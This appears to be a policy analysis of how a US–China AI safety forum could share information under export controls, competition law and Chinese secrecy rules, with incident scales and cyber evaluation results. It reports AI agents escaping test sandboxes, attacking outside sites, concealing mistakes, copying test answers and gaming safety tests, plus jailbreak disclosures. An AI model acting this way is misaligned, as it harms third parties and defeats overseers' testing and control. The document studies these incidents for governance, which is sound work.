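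If an engineer attends on Zhipu's behalf, the organiser should treat anything the engineer hears as a disclosure to Zhipu, even if the engineer signs a personal confidentiality agreement.

Ownership may soon affect which companies are restricted. Traditionally, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. In September 2025, BIS extended them to foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that listed parties' stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. Under the rule, restrictions pass from a company to those it owns, not to its investors, so Alibaba's investment in Zhipu would not make Alibaba subject to Zhipu's restrictions.

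The US government has suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports an extension through 10 January 2027. The law firm links the extension to the trade truce, under which Beijing suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. It also warns that, even during the suspension, exporters must look into a foreign customer's ownership when they see signs of a listed owner. A forum that plans to meet in 2027 should ask every Chinese participant for its ownership structure now.

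### The standards rule and its origin in telecoms

American companies have already had to work out how to take part in technical meetings with a Chinese company under US export restrictions. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, while Huawei was helping to develop 5G standards. Within a week, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies continue that work. Despite the licence, uncertainty led American companies to stop sharing information in standards bodies, and some bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to meet, according to the rule published in Federal Register (2024).

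BIS replaced the temporary licence with narrower permissions in 2020 and 2022, then took much standards work out of the export rules altogether in July 2024. The exemption has two conditions:

- The technology or software must be EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or in a few specified groups, such as some encryption technology.
- Members must release it for a published standard, or for one that they intend to publish.

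The definition of a standard includes any document that sets rules, guidelines or technical characteristics for common and repeated use. The exemption also covers checking whether products conform to a standard. A safety forum that wrote a public method for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could probably use the exemption, even if Zhipu took part. The exemption would not cover technology for intrusion software, which BIS controls for national security reasons.

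A forum cannot make confidential incident warnings exempt by adding "standards" to its agenda. One organisation told BIS that it was missing time-sensitive news of cyber incidents because its information-sharing did not count as standards work. Another commenter feared that listed companies would withhold the security flaws they discovered, and some asked BIS to cover discussions of emerging issues. BIS accepted most of the proposed changes to the definition, but it kept the requirement of a published standard.

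A forum could run a standards group with listed members and a separate confidential group without them. Commenters said that organisations would have to restructure their groups and monitor what members said. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Small safety organisations would find this harder to manage than Google or Microsoft would.

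### The repealed control on model weights

The United States has had no export control specific to model weights since 19 November 2026. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the earlier control came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models.

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes the control on model weights, which began at 10^26 training operations. The control excluded published weights and closed models trained with less compute than the largest published model, so any developer could have exempted some closed models by publishing a large enough model. Weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips could be covered. BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the criteria.

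In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would withdraw it. The text remained in BIS's regulations, as Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted, and the April 2026 version still contains the part on foreign-made weights. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule removed both that part and the main control. Someone reading an older copy of the regulations could easily conclude that the control still applies.

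Even after the repeal, a company will probably need a licence before giving Zhipu the unpublished weights of an American model, because those weights still count as an item in the United States.

Letting Chinese experts query a model on its developer's servers is legally easier. The older BIS guidance on rented computing, which WilmerHale quotes, is based on the provider sending the user no software or technology. The November limits also start far above what a short safety test would use. But the model's answers could contain controlled technology, such as code for breaking into a system, so the developer would still need to limit what the testers could ask.

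### Competition law and agreements on pace

Competition law applies whether or not any member is Chinese. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually find an agreement between rivals to restrict output illegal without considering whether it had benefits. A promise by OpenAI and Google to release no new model before March could closely resemble such an agreement.

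Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would drive down prices and lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same claim, although they could try to distinguish a limited safety measure from a general restriction on output.

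European and Chinese law create similar risks. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over talks about cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies were allowed to develop the technology together, but the Commission found that they had also agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, but exempts some agreements that serve the public interest.

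Sharing a test method or a warning about an attack is much safer. Courts normally weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to cause competition problems. Members should still not discuss prices, customers, unreleased products or launch dates.

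These distinctions affect the proposals for pacing. Anthropic can postpone its own training run without asking anyone. Companies can also sign a text like the Seoul commitments, in which each sets its own risk thresholds. A commitment that takes effect only once competitors have signed is legally much riskier, because each company holds back in return for the others doing so. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask a government to impose a limit, and if the government imposes one, they can obey it without agreeing among themselves.

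The calls in 2026 for a competition-law exemption do not appear to have produced one by early December. The enforcement agencies can say they do not plan to sue, but that does not stop private lawsuits, and a general exemption would need an act of Congress. A narrower route is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president authorise voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A president might be reluctant to use a defence statute to approve an agreement that included Chinese companies, and approval would not protect members from European or Chinese law.

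### What Chinese participants may disclose

China's export controls also apply to some conversations. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers controlled technology and related data, including when a Chinese company or citizen provides them to a foreigner. A separate catalogue restricts exports of certain civilian technologies, and a 2020 revision added several kinds of AI, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis. A company needs initial approval before it begins substantive negotiations over a restricted technology, so a Chinese developer may have to consult the authorities before it even accepts an invitation to a forum.

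Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules, companies must pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Under rules from March 2024, a company need not treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have publicly classified the data as important. The Data Security Law also forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without permission. A forum that might pass members' reports to a national regulator should say so in advance, since a Chinese member may need to find out whether this prohibition applies.

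Of these laws, China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities conflict most directly with an exchange about cyber abilities. They forbid sharing details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If DeepSeek's model found a flaw in an American web browser, DeepSeek could tell the browser's maker but not the rest of the forum. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must also report it to China's industry ministry within 48 hours. An American member who privately warned Alibaba about a flaw in its software could therefore cause the Chinese government to learn of the flaw before a fix exists.

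Secrecy laws are harder to apply because they are broader. The Anti-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests, not only formal state secrets. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, includes scientific and technological secrets and requires state bodies to protect less sensitive "work secrets". An engineer who cannot tell what these laws cover has good reason to say very little. This uncertainty affects state laboratories and universities even more than private developers, although the laboratories and universities may otherwise seem easier to work with.

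A confidentiality agreement cannot override Chinese members' duty under China's National Intelligence Law to support state intelligence work. American members must also obey lawful demands from their own government. The forum's agreement should require members to notify the others of any official demand for their information, where the law allows, and should not promise absolute secrecy.

### Travel and the choice of venue

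The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. Those who went were reportedly told to declare their plans beforehand and to brief officials afterward on what they did and whom they met. This guidance was not a published law, and the practice may have changed since. A forum can ask Chinese guests whether it applies to them, but should not press for an answer that could get them into trouble.

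Visas are a more ordinary obstacle. US consulates can send applicants who work on sensitive technology for extra security checks, which may take weeks or months. Organisers of a meeting in Washington therefore have to send invitations early, and should name a substitute in case an invited engineer's visa does not arrive.

Singapore is a practical alternative. It has had a mutual visa exemption with China for short visits since February 2024, and Americans can also enter without a visa for short stays. Its AI safety institute belongs to the international testing network, which may make technical staff easier to find.

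US export law still applies when a forum meets in a neutral country. The rules cover spoken and written exchanges "in the United States or abroad", so an American engineer needs the same licence in Singapore as in San Francisco. An engineer can also export technology over a video call. BIS exempts the storage and transmission of files with strong end-to-end encryption, as long as nobody intentionally stores them in China or certain other countries. That exemption helps with the forum's servers, but a Zhipu employee who decrypts and reads a file has still received the technology in it.

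### Why Chinese companies can govern open-source projects

Chinese companies, including listed ones, already help run technical organisations based in the United States. The PyTorch Foundation supports PyTorch, free software for building and training AI models. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon became Platinum members, which gave each a seat on the governing board, according to The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members*. Ant Group joined at a lower level, and Huawei had been a member since 2023.

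Huawei and Cambricon are both on the US Entity List, Cambricon since December 2022. They can still take part in technical work on PyTorch because anyone may download, change and redistribute its published code, so the export rules no longer cover it. *Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon join PyTorch Foundation board* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that more than 250 organisations in China already contribute to projects connected with the foundation. Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon, the two new Platinum members, also have seats on the foundation's technical advisory council, where they are expected to work on support for different kinds of chips.

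A safety forum could copy this model by developing test software and public standards in a public repository, holding technical discussions on an open mailing list, and giving Chinese developers a vote on the rules. None of that would require a licence for ordinary published code. Paying membership dues or holding a board seat does not transfer technology either, though a board member can still receive controlled technology in a private briefing.

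The precedent does not cover confidential findings. A developer that discovers a way past its model's safeguards may not want to publish the method until it has a fix, and the exemption for published information does not apply until the method is published. Open-source projects face the same problem on a smaller scale when they handle unpatched security flaws in private. Sharing such findings may be the main reason for a safety forum to meet.

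### A closed session with Zhipu

Suppose a forum invites Zhipu, which is still on the Entity List, to a closed session in Singapore. An American developer wants to discuss how well its newest model can find and exploit software flaws, but neither company has a licence for the exchange. The table shows how the American developer could divide its material.

| Material | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
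| Test scores and methods from a public report | May share | Already published |
| A statement that the model passed the developer's own risk threshold, without technical details | Probably may share | Unlikely to count as technology |
| An EAR99 contribution to a draft test standard that the forum intends to publish | May share | The standards rule applies |
| Unpublished test code or detailed instructions for improving the model's score | Needs a licence | Even EAR99 technology needs one for Zhipu |
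| The model's unpublished weights | Needs a licence | The repeal ended the special control, not Zhipu's restrictions |
| A working attack, or technology for developing one | Leave out | On the control list, and BIS would probably refuse a licence |
| An undisclosed flaw in a third company's product | Leave out and warn the maker | Zhipu is not responsible for the fix |
| The next model's release date, or a proposal to delay it together | Leave out | Competition law |

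The case in the seventh row is harder if the flaw is in Zhipu's own software. The American controls on intrusion-software technology exempt reports of a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it. But Zhipu is still on the Entity List, so unpublished technical detail in the warning may need a licence. The forum should settle this with BIS before an emergency, because an attacker could exploit the flaw before a licence is granted.

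Zhipu can discuss its published models and test results, but should first check any unreleased technology against China's export catalogue. It must not reveal undisclosed flaws in another company's products to anyone but that company. If Zhipu's engineers expect to brief officials after the trip, the American developer should assume that those officials will learn what it presents.

If the guest were Moonshot, and Moonshot remained off the Entity List, the American developer could probably share the unpublished EAR99 test code without a licence, but it would still have to withhold the working attack and the release date. With Zhipu as the guest, the developer could lawfully share the test code if it was willing to publish it before the session.

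## What members can safely tell one another

Information that members may lawfully share can still help an attacker or a competitor. Before agreeing to exchange any kind of information, a forum should ask how much it would improve other members' safety and how much it would help someone who wanted to cause harm or catch up. By this test, incident reports are the best kind of information to share and training details are the worst.

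### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined what could go wrong when rival countries do technical safety work together. They identified four risks:

- The work might make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help the rival more than it helps the country that shares.
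- It might reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It might give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then assessed four areas of work against these risks and judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on two of them, verification and protocols. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it, and can often be limited to confirming what a party has already claimed. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including those for reporting incidents, and mostly contain what everyone already knows.

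Infrastructure and evaluations were harder to share safely. A computing cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Evaluations can involve elicitation, which means getting the best possible performance from a model. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and was later built into some developers' products. A tester who explains how to measure a dangerous ability may therefore also reveal how to increase it.

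These are judgements based on game theory and historical cases, and the paper did not compare the benefits of the four areas. None of its 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, so Chinese researchers might rank the risks differently. Bucknall and colleagues did not advise against all work on evaluations, because testing whether a model produces false or biased content reveals much less than testing whether it can attack a network.

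### Where American and Chinese documents agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for topics on which the two countries agree. They collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of governance discussed, then rated how closely the two countries' views matched.

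| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; simulated attacks |
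| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

A moderate rating can hide a large difference. CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American documents focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already do. Two institutes could therefore both report that a model had passed a chemical safety test even though they had tested different things.

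The American half of the comparison is also out of date. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and the most important of these documents, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, is no longer in force. Two researchers rated each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not formally measure how often they had agreed.

Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers, but they differ on two subjects. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, while Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could avoid revealing secrets by working on less sensitive tests. Bucknall and colleagues also put incident standards among the easier subjects, but Siddiqui and colleagues found little overlap on disclosure.

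The two papers conflict largely because one is about what is safe to share and the other is about what the two countries already agree on. Incident reporting is fairly safe, but a forum cannot assume that members mean the same thing by it. Governments can discuss which dangers evaluations should test for without companies exchanging elicitation techniques.

### Six kinds of information, ranked

The table ranks six kinds of information from easiest to hardest to share. It separates rival developers from attackers because they want different things. The ratings are judgements, and a forum could reasonably change some of them.

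| Information | Value to other members' safety | Gain to a rival developer | Gain to an attacker | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports without the method | High | Low | Low | All members |
| Evaluation methods | High | Low, except for elicitation techniques | Low for most subjects | All members, except for elicitation and weapons-related tests |
| Evaluation results | Medium | Medium | Low | All members, as a pass or fail against a stated threshold |
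| Safeguard designs | Medium | Low | High if detailed | All members, in general terms |
| Vulnerabilities | Very high for those affected | Medium | Very high until someone fixes them | Whoever can fix them |
| Training details | Low | High | Low | Nobody, apart from a few agreed measurements |

Evaluation results show competitors how far ahead a developer is, but a developer may decide that the benefit of sharing them outweighs this. In November 2026, OpenAI published internal measurements of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered shared safety measures more urgent, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI's test text came from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat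 the measurement.

Sharing safeguard designs has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could do so partly because the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. An AI developer could similarly tell a rival that a second model checks every answer before the user sees it, without listing the requests the second model fails to catch.

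Vulnerabilities are the hardest case because the people who most need the details are few. Members can still tell everyone else how serious a flaw is. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a rating for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three: how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A member could share these scores without revealing the jailbreak.

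The draft covers only cyberattacks, and the Frontier Model Forum advised against relying on it during the comment period, which ran until 21 December. The draft compares a jailbroken model with the other tools an attacker could use. If a Chinese open-weight model will already do the same task, a jailbreak of an American model may score zero for added ability. Members therefore need to know what Chinese models can do to rate flaws in their own models.

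A warning is useful only if the recipient reads it. Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, emailed Moonshot on 27 July 2026 about a jailbreak of two Kimi models and wrote again about a week later. It published a blog post about the jailbreak on 12 September, 47 days after the first email, but left out the key details of the method. Mindgard said Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*. Moonshot told the BBC it valued contributions from outsiders and was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

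### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Both governments have accepted incident reporting in principle. Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed to create an AI dialogue to reach a common understanding of the technology's benefits and threats. Washington had also proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Perfil's *OpenAI*, a report in Spanish. The dialogue and the mechanism both became public policy after the summit.

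By early December, it was unclear whether either was operating. Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese AI strategy institute, told the Hong Kong forum described earlier that the two sides should next align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which incidents each must report, according to The Free Press Journal.

Gong is right to start with a shared definition, because without one each government could keep its promise and report nothing. A Chinese regulator might count a politically forbidden answer as a serious incident while an American one counted only break-ins, and each would send warnings the other couldn't use. Bucknall and colleagues likewise suggest that countries first agree on what an incident is, then on what information to share with whom and how serious an event must be before reporting is compulsory. The agreed text should be in both English and Chinese, because 安全 can mean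 either safety or security.

Even a working government channel would not replace reports between developers. It would cover only incidents that affect national security and miss many of the smaller failures that developers can learn from.

Developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI officials knew for weeks before the public did that the company's agents had taken over a German website. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot each reported incidents months after they happened.

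OpenAI responded on 16 September with its own disclosure rules. Employees flag unexpected behaviour, safety teams investigate, and the company may publish a case before the investigation ends. Complex cases, especially those that affect outsiders, go through a separate "Large Investigation" process (Varghese, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*). The rules are a useful model for a forum, but OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. The company acknowledged that the industry has no common standard and said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

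### OpenAI's proposal for common standards

Five days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international technical standards under American leadership. They would cover how to measure models' abilities, how far AI systems have automated AI research, how people oversee that research, and how developers report incidents. The standards for reporting incidents would include common severity levels and reporting thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

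The work would build on existing AI safety institutes. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would coordinate them. NDTV Profit lists the partner countries as India, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore and South Korea. China is not among them. Each country would decide whether to write the standards into law, and developers would not need permission to release a model.

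Exame reports that OpenAI also spoke favourably of the US–China dialogue. But the group that would write the severity levels has no Chinese institute, and the two governments would then need similar levels for their incident channel. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), a summary of a Gizmodo article, raises the problem of whether Beijing would trust standards defined by Washington. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests. Their example is Chinese, but the warning also applies to an American company that wants its own government to lead.

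The institutes could send their draft levels to CnAISDA and the Chinese developers before settling them, which would not require anyone to share confidential information. A mixed forum could also write its own short scale. The example below classifies incidents by what the model did, so members do not have to agree about the model's motives or about politics.

| Level | What the model did | Example | Who should hear, and when |
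|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broke a rule but stayed inside its operator's systems | A model conceals a mistake | All members, in a summary every three months |
| 2 | Reached the outside world without permission but did not break into anything | An OpenAI model uploaded a file to a public hosting service in October 2025 so that it could cite it | All members, within three working days |
| 3 | Broke into or altered someone else's system | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | The victim and the developer's government within 24 hours; all members within three working days |
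| 4 | Endangered lives or disrupted an essential service | A hypothetical attack on a hospital network | Governments immediately; members as soon as it is safe |

### An agent that leaves its test environment

The first practical difficulty is deciding who must report an incident. In August 2026, the American company Frontier Security said Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet. *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026), a repost from Gizmodo, describes a loophole in testing software from Britain's AI safety institute. Kimi K3 did not try to break into outside websites, so the escape would be a level 2 incident.

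Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, wrote that the British institute operated the environment. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) says only that the institute developed it. The difference matters because whoever ran the test has the records. Moonshot had published the model's weights, so it might not have known about the test. A sensible rule is that whoever runs a test files the report and sends copies to the model's developer and the test software's maintainer.

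The second difficulty is describing the event fairly. OpenAI said in its first public notice about Hugging Face that its models were taking a test of cyber abilities with reduced cyber safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Many news outlets still wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that such language hides the difference between a loss of control and a badly designed task. A report should therefore record the agent's instructions and tools.

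Suppose a Chinese member tests an unreleased agent on security exercises. The test environment blocks the internet except for one server, which supplies software packages and runs another company's software. In three of 400 runs, the agent uses a flaw in that server to get online, finds the answers on a public code site and submits them. Staff notice nine hours later.

The table shows how the member could fill in its report. "Nobody" means nobody in the forum, because the maker of the server software still needs the details of the flaw.

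| Field | Entry | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter and contact | Company name, with a contact who reads Chinese and English | All members |
| Severity | Level 2 | All members |
| Type of system | Unreleased general-purpose agent | All members |
| Task and tools | Solve security exercises, with permission to run code | All members |
| Safeguards during the test | Internet blocked except for one necessary service; refusals of cyber requests switched off | All members |
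| What happened | The agent got online through the permitted service and copied answers from a public site | All members |
| Frequency | Three of 400 runs | All members |
| Outside effects | Downloaded public files; no sign of access to private systems | All members |
| Detection | Staff noticed unusual traffic after nine hours | All members |
| Advice | Check every permitted connection, search old logs for similar traffic, and keep test answers off public sites | All members |
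| Possible effects on essential services | None found; otherwise, the names of the operators affected | Governments only |
| Detailed results on dangerous cyber tasks | Scores, and how they compare with the national-security threshold | Governments only |
| The flaw in the server software | Technical description, for the software's maker | Nobody |
| Prompts, attack code and full logs | Kept by the reporter | Nobody |
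| Model weights, training method and release date | Kept by the reporter | Nobody |

Other developers can follow all the advice without knowing how the flaw works. An attacker who got the members' version would learn that a permitted connection can be a way out, which most security specialists already know. The report does not name the server software, partly because of China's rules on undisclosed flaws.

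Under "governments only", Chinese and American developers would each report first to their own government, which would then decide whether to notify the other government. This prevents the forum from becoming a second diplomatic channel, but it lets either government withhold the information.

The frequency field is important because it puts the number of incidents in context. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that a count of incidents means little without the number of opportunities for one to occur. Three escapes in 400 runs is a rate of 0.75%. Another member with three escapes in 40,000 runs would have a rate a hundred times lower. These rates are comparable only if the agents had similar tasks and tools, which is another reason to include those fields.

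The reporter shouldn't wait until it can complete every field. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates detection, investigation and external reporting. A forum could ask for a partial notice soon after detection, followed by a fuller report after 30 days.

### Charter terms on information

The terms below could go into a forum's charter. The time limits are starting points for negotiation.

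| Subject | Model term | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Members mark each document "public", "members" or "named recipients". An unmarked document counts as "members". | An engineer forwards a warning without knowing that it was private. |
| Permitted use | Members use confidential reports only to improve safety, and never to train models, win customers or lobby against the reporter. | Developers stay silent because competitors would exploit their honesty. |
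| Government access | Members submit nothing that they could not accept another member's government reading. | A member relies on a promise of secrecy that the recipient cannot legally keep. |
| Reciprocity | Every member reports incidents at level 2 or above, using the same fields. Each quarter, a member with none confirms this in writing. | Some members read everyone else's reports and contribute nothing. |
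| Contact | Each member names a contact for warnings, who replies within two working days. | A warning waits for weeks in an unread inbox. |
| Working groups | A group on a sensitive subject keeps its own membership and files. The forum tells all members that the group exists, what it covers and how to qualify. | One sensitive subject blocks all cooperation, or some members secretly form an inner forum. |
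| Publication | The forum publishes a summary of each incident within 90 days. The reporter may remove dangerous details but may not block the summary. | Members hide embarrassing incidents, and developers outside the forum repeat them. |

Reciprocity should mean that every member gives equally complete answers, not that every member files the same number of reports. A small developer that runs few tests will probably find fewer incidents than Google, and a quota would encourage trivial reports. If a company states in writing that nothing happened and is later found to have hidden an incident, other members can cite that statement against it, although the forum needs a separate procedure for dealing with breaches.

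The rule on working groups is a compromise. American developers could keep the companies they accuse of distillation out of their working group on the subject. Chinese members would at least know that the group existed, though they might still resent it.

Publication will be the hardest term to agree on. A Chinese developer may need official approval before it releases anything about a security incident, and an American one may worry about lawsuits or its share price. The forum could therefore begin with summaries that leave out the company and country. This would protect the developers that report incidents, but outsiders could not tell which developers had repeated failures. The charter should set a date, perhaps after the first year, for summaries to start naming the developer.

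## Checking members' claims and handling breaches

A forum can check a lot about many Chinese models without their developers' help. Once Zhipu or DeepSeek has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model privately and measure what it can do. It is much harder to check what happened before publication, so a forum needs someone who can confirm members' claims about it and a procedure for handling false ones.

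### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models since 2025, starting with DeepSeek's. It later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a Zhipu model in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared both models with American ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The two institutes then jointly wrote *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

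| Tester | Chinese model | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months older |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four subjects | Similar to GPT-5.2, about six months older; four months behind on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks; a simulated network attack | Four months behind on the tasks; almost seven on the attack |
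| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | Five months behind on the tasks; below a seven-month-old model on the attack |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 41 software flaws to exploit; the same network attack | Well below the best American models, above GLM-5.2 |

AISI's short tasks range from ones that suit a data analyst to ones that need ten years of security experience. Its simulated attack has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten attempts.

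AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. V4 Pro did worse on the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the best cyber models, so V4 Pro's lag there was probably longer than seven months. AISI treats simulated attacks as weaker evidence than short tasks because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls partway through an attack, AISI also cannot tell whether it lacks the cyber skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and the study covers only cyber skills.

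CAISI's figure of eight months rests on a statistical method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, V4 Pro would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. CAISI estimates how far V4 Pro lags by finding the date when the best American models scored about the same.

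Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their first results on 23 July, but ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 attack steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

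### How far to trust the results

CAISI's tests have already corrected some of the developers' claims. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI's results put it level with one that was eight months old. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another.

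Neither company seems to have invented its numbers, since CAISI got the same results when it repeated some of their published tests. More likely, they reported tests that suited their models or had tuned their models to public test questions.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and pointed out that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed roughly constant while the gap CAISI measured was widening. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which protects against one kind of bias. But a Chinese developer cannot repeat PortBench, so it has to trust CAISI's score, much as CAISI would have to trust DeepSeek's claims if it did not run its own tests.

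Another complaint is slow publication. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. A forum that relied on government tests would need governments to promise to publish the results by a fixed date.

Private tests can reverse the ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security tested seven models in November 2026 on finding flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, ahead of five closed American models. Each application environment held only 14 flaws, so its lead over third-placed Gemini 3.8 Flash, which found 86%, amounts to about one flaw. The test also used A Security's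 own system of four agents, and another system might have suited the American models better.

By contrast, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 simulated attacks in a test by the security firm Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

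Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have become much better at noticing tests. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. American models recognise tests too, which is a reason to improve the tests for everyone.

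### Chinese tests of American models

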